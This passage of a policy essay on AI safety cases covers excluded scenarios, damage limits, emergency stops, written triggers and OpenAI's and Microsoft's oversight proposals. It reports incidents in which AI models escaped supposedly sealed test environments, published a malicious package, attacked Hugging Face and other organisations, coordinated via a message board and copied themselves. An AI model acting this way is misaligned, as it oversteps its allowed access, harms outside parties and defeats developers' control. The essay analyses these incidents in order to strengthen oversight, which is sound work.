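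The developer also has to decide how broadly to define the scenario that occurred. Defining it as "a model publishes a malicious package during a hacking test" would be too narrow to help with the next unexpected failure. A broader definition, "a model reaches outside systems from an environment that its developer believes is sealed", would cover all four of Anthropic's incidents and the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic has added a misconfigured exercise with no permitted solution to its pre-release tests, but expects that other gaps remain.

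The line between scenarios a safety case addresses and those it excludes can move without a new pathway. Anthropic had already observed milder forms of recklessness and biased reasoning, but it says the incidents changed its view of how severe the consequences of such behavior can be. In its August scheme, that change would raise the expected harm from known misalignment.

### Preparing for excluded scenarios

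A developer can limit damage without knowing which scenario will cause it. The payroll company could refuse to send more than $500,000 a day to newly changed bank accounts unless a person has confirmed the changes with the customer. The limit works the same way whether the cause is a scheming agent, a criminal or a bug.

How well a limit on the rate of damage works depends on how quickly somebody notices a problem. If a thief takes the full $500,000 every day, the company loses $1.5 million in three days, about as long as AISI took to discover its incident. Over three months, the loss reaches about $45 million. A rate limit therefore also needs a monitor or a limit on total damage.

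Developers have begun to install such limits. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an automatic check that blocks a model's attempt to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a person. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that OpenAI trains models without internet access and automatically stops their work if a monitor detects that they have reached it. For research workloads, OpenAI can also halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, but this helps only if someone knows to give the order.

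A response plan specifies who can order a stop, which systems to isolate, how to restore them and whom to warn. Staff can rehearse it without predicting the cause of the emergency. AISI needed about an hour to stop its agents, and Anthropic halted all its cybersecurity evaluations on the day it found signs of trouble. OpenAI staff who traced the agents' message board in June advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. If the plan had been to stop the test by default, someone would have had to justify continuing it.

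Triggers written in advance do the same for exclusions by specifying which events oblige a developer to reconsider a scenario it left out. The payroll company might record the following triggers for its backdoor scenario.

| Reason for the exclusion | Event that reopens it |
|---|---|
| The agent can't build a working backdoor | A new version of the agent succeeds in a test |
| The reviewing model would flag a backdoor | The reviewer misses more than 5% of planted flaws in a month |
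| The agent can't reach the payment system | The agent reaches any forbidden system, even harmlessly |
| There is no sign that agents would collude | Another company reports that its agents did |

The company could also set an expiry date for every exclusion, in case nobody notices a trigger. A rule that reopened the question for each new generation of models might have led AISI to reconsider its internet access sooner. Anthropic responded quickly to an incident at another company, but nothing in its account suggests that a written trigger required it to.

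Warnings from staff are a poor substitute for a written trigger. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two employees raised concerns with executives months before OpenAI's models attacked other organisations. The executives replied that tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. If there had been a written trigger, the executives would have had to break their own rule to respond this way.

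Rules may still fail in a company that doesn't want to follow them. *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (The News International, 2026) reports that David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before he resigned, blames the company's culture, not a missing rule. Managers under pressure can decide that an ambiguous trigger has not been met. They have less room to do so when the trigger is a figure or a date, which an outside auditor can also check.

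### The proposals from OpenAI and Microsoft

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, guidelines that apply much of this to training. They say developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its attempts. Ideally this documentation would be a safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". Most of the safety cases and risk reports developers had published before then covered the use of finished models, but some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in development.

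In *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese summary of the guidelines, 卜 describes how the process would work. The documentation covers alignment training, containment and monitoring. A member of another team looks for flaws in the argument, independently assesses the risk, and writes a dissent report that the training team must answer. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run.

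Two provisions apply after training has begun. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time, the run pauses automatically. If somebody discovers a problem that might invalidate the safety case, such as a new security flaw, the company must start a plan to pause all the affected runs. The second provision is a trigger for reconsidering an excluded scenario. It covers flawed assumptions as well as incidents, so training could stop before any model had exploited the flaw.

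The guidelines also require OpenAI to investigate severe misalignment incidents and publish its findings. OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify these practices. The summary gives no time limit for acknowledging an alert, and no test for which discoveries might invalidate a case. A new security flaw is an obvious example, but it is less clear whether the training team would have to pause if a test showed that the model was somewhat better at deceiving monitors than the safety case assumed. The leaders with the vetoes also work for OpenAI, so a run could continue even if everyone outside the company objected.

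Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait*, published in December 2026, would give governments more of this work. It recommends that legislation establish powers before anyone knows which capability will require them. Authorities would first require more information, tests or safeguards, and could then restrict access to computing power. For systems with serious potential consequences, Microsoft wants an externally controlled "safety brake" that can pause, isolate or shut down unauthorised activity, and wants operators to test it.

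Microsoft distinguishes mandatory reporting of critical incidents from protected sharing of near misses and warning signs. Companies might disclose a harmless escape more readily if regulators could not punish them for it, and other developers could act on the report. Governments would prepare recovery plans and hold exercises for severe incidents.

The paper's executive summary does not specify who would control the brake, what evidence would justify using it or how severe an incident must be before a company has to report it. Microsoft acknowledges that its framework does not provide every answer, but whether the powers would work in time depends on these details. A regulator that had to prove serious harm before using the brake could not have acted during any of the five incidents.

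### The cost and where to stop

Preparing for excluded scenarios takes a lot of computing power, time and staff. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks after the July incidents. It had already moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy as part of a security effort that began before the incidents.

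Critics can object that preparing for excluded scenarios has no natural stopping point. Engineers can use a design basis to judge when they have done enough. But once a developer agrees to prepare for scenarios outside its safety case, someone can always propose a worse one, and the developer can't dismiss it as too improbable.

The best reply is that the number of general measures needn't grow with the number of scenarios. Suppose the payroll company's daily limit costs $50,000 a year in staff time and would reduce a $200 million theft to $1.5 million. It pays for itself if the chance of such a theft, from any cause, is above about one in 4,000 a year. A further measure that costs the same and reduces the loss from $1.5 million to $500,000 pays for itself only if that chance is above one in 20. If the company thinks the chance is lower than that, it can stop at the daily limit. To decide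 what to buy, it still needs a rough idea of how likely large thefts are overall, but it doesn't need to think of every way to commit one.

An AI developer could also control costs by making realistic assumptions about excluded scenarios, as nuclear engineers do for design extension conditions. For example, it could test its emergency stop under ordinary working conditions without proving that the stop would survive every simultaneous failure.

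Preparing only for the most capable models saves money but adds risk. Constantin reports that OpenAI was not running the new monitoring on the model that escaped, because the company had underestimated the model's capabilities. OpenAI now requires the monitoring for reinforcement learning on all models at least as capable as its Sol model. This threshold limits the cost, but OpenAI must still judge correctly which models fall below it.

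The reply is also weaker for harm that nobody can reverse. The payroll company can cap a theft and recover from it, but no response plan lets a developer recall a model that has copied itself to unknown computers. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies extreme risks from AI, argues that lists of worrying scenarios and warning signs will always be incomplete in ways that could be fatal. MIRI's *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* proposes that developers estimate the total risk of an approach and halt it if the risk exceeds the expected benefits. Developers can't yet estimate this reliably, but they also can't rely on correcting the safety case after the first failure if the harm is irreversible.
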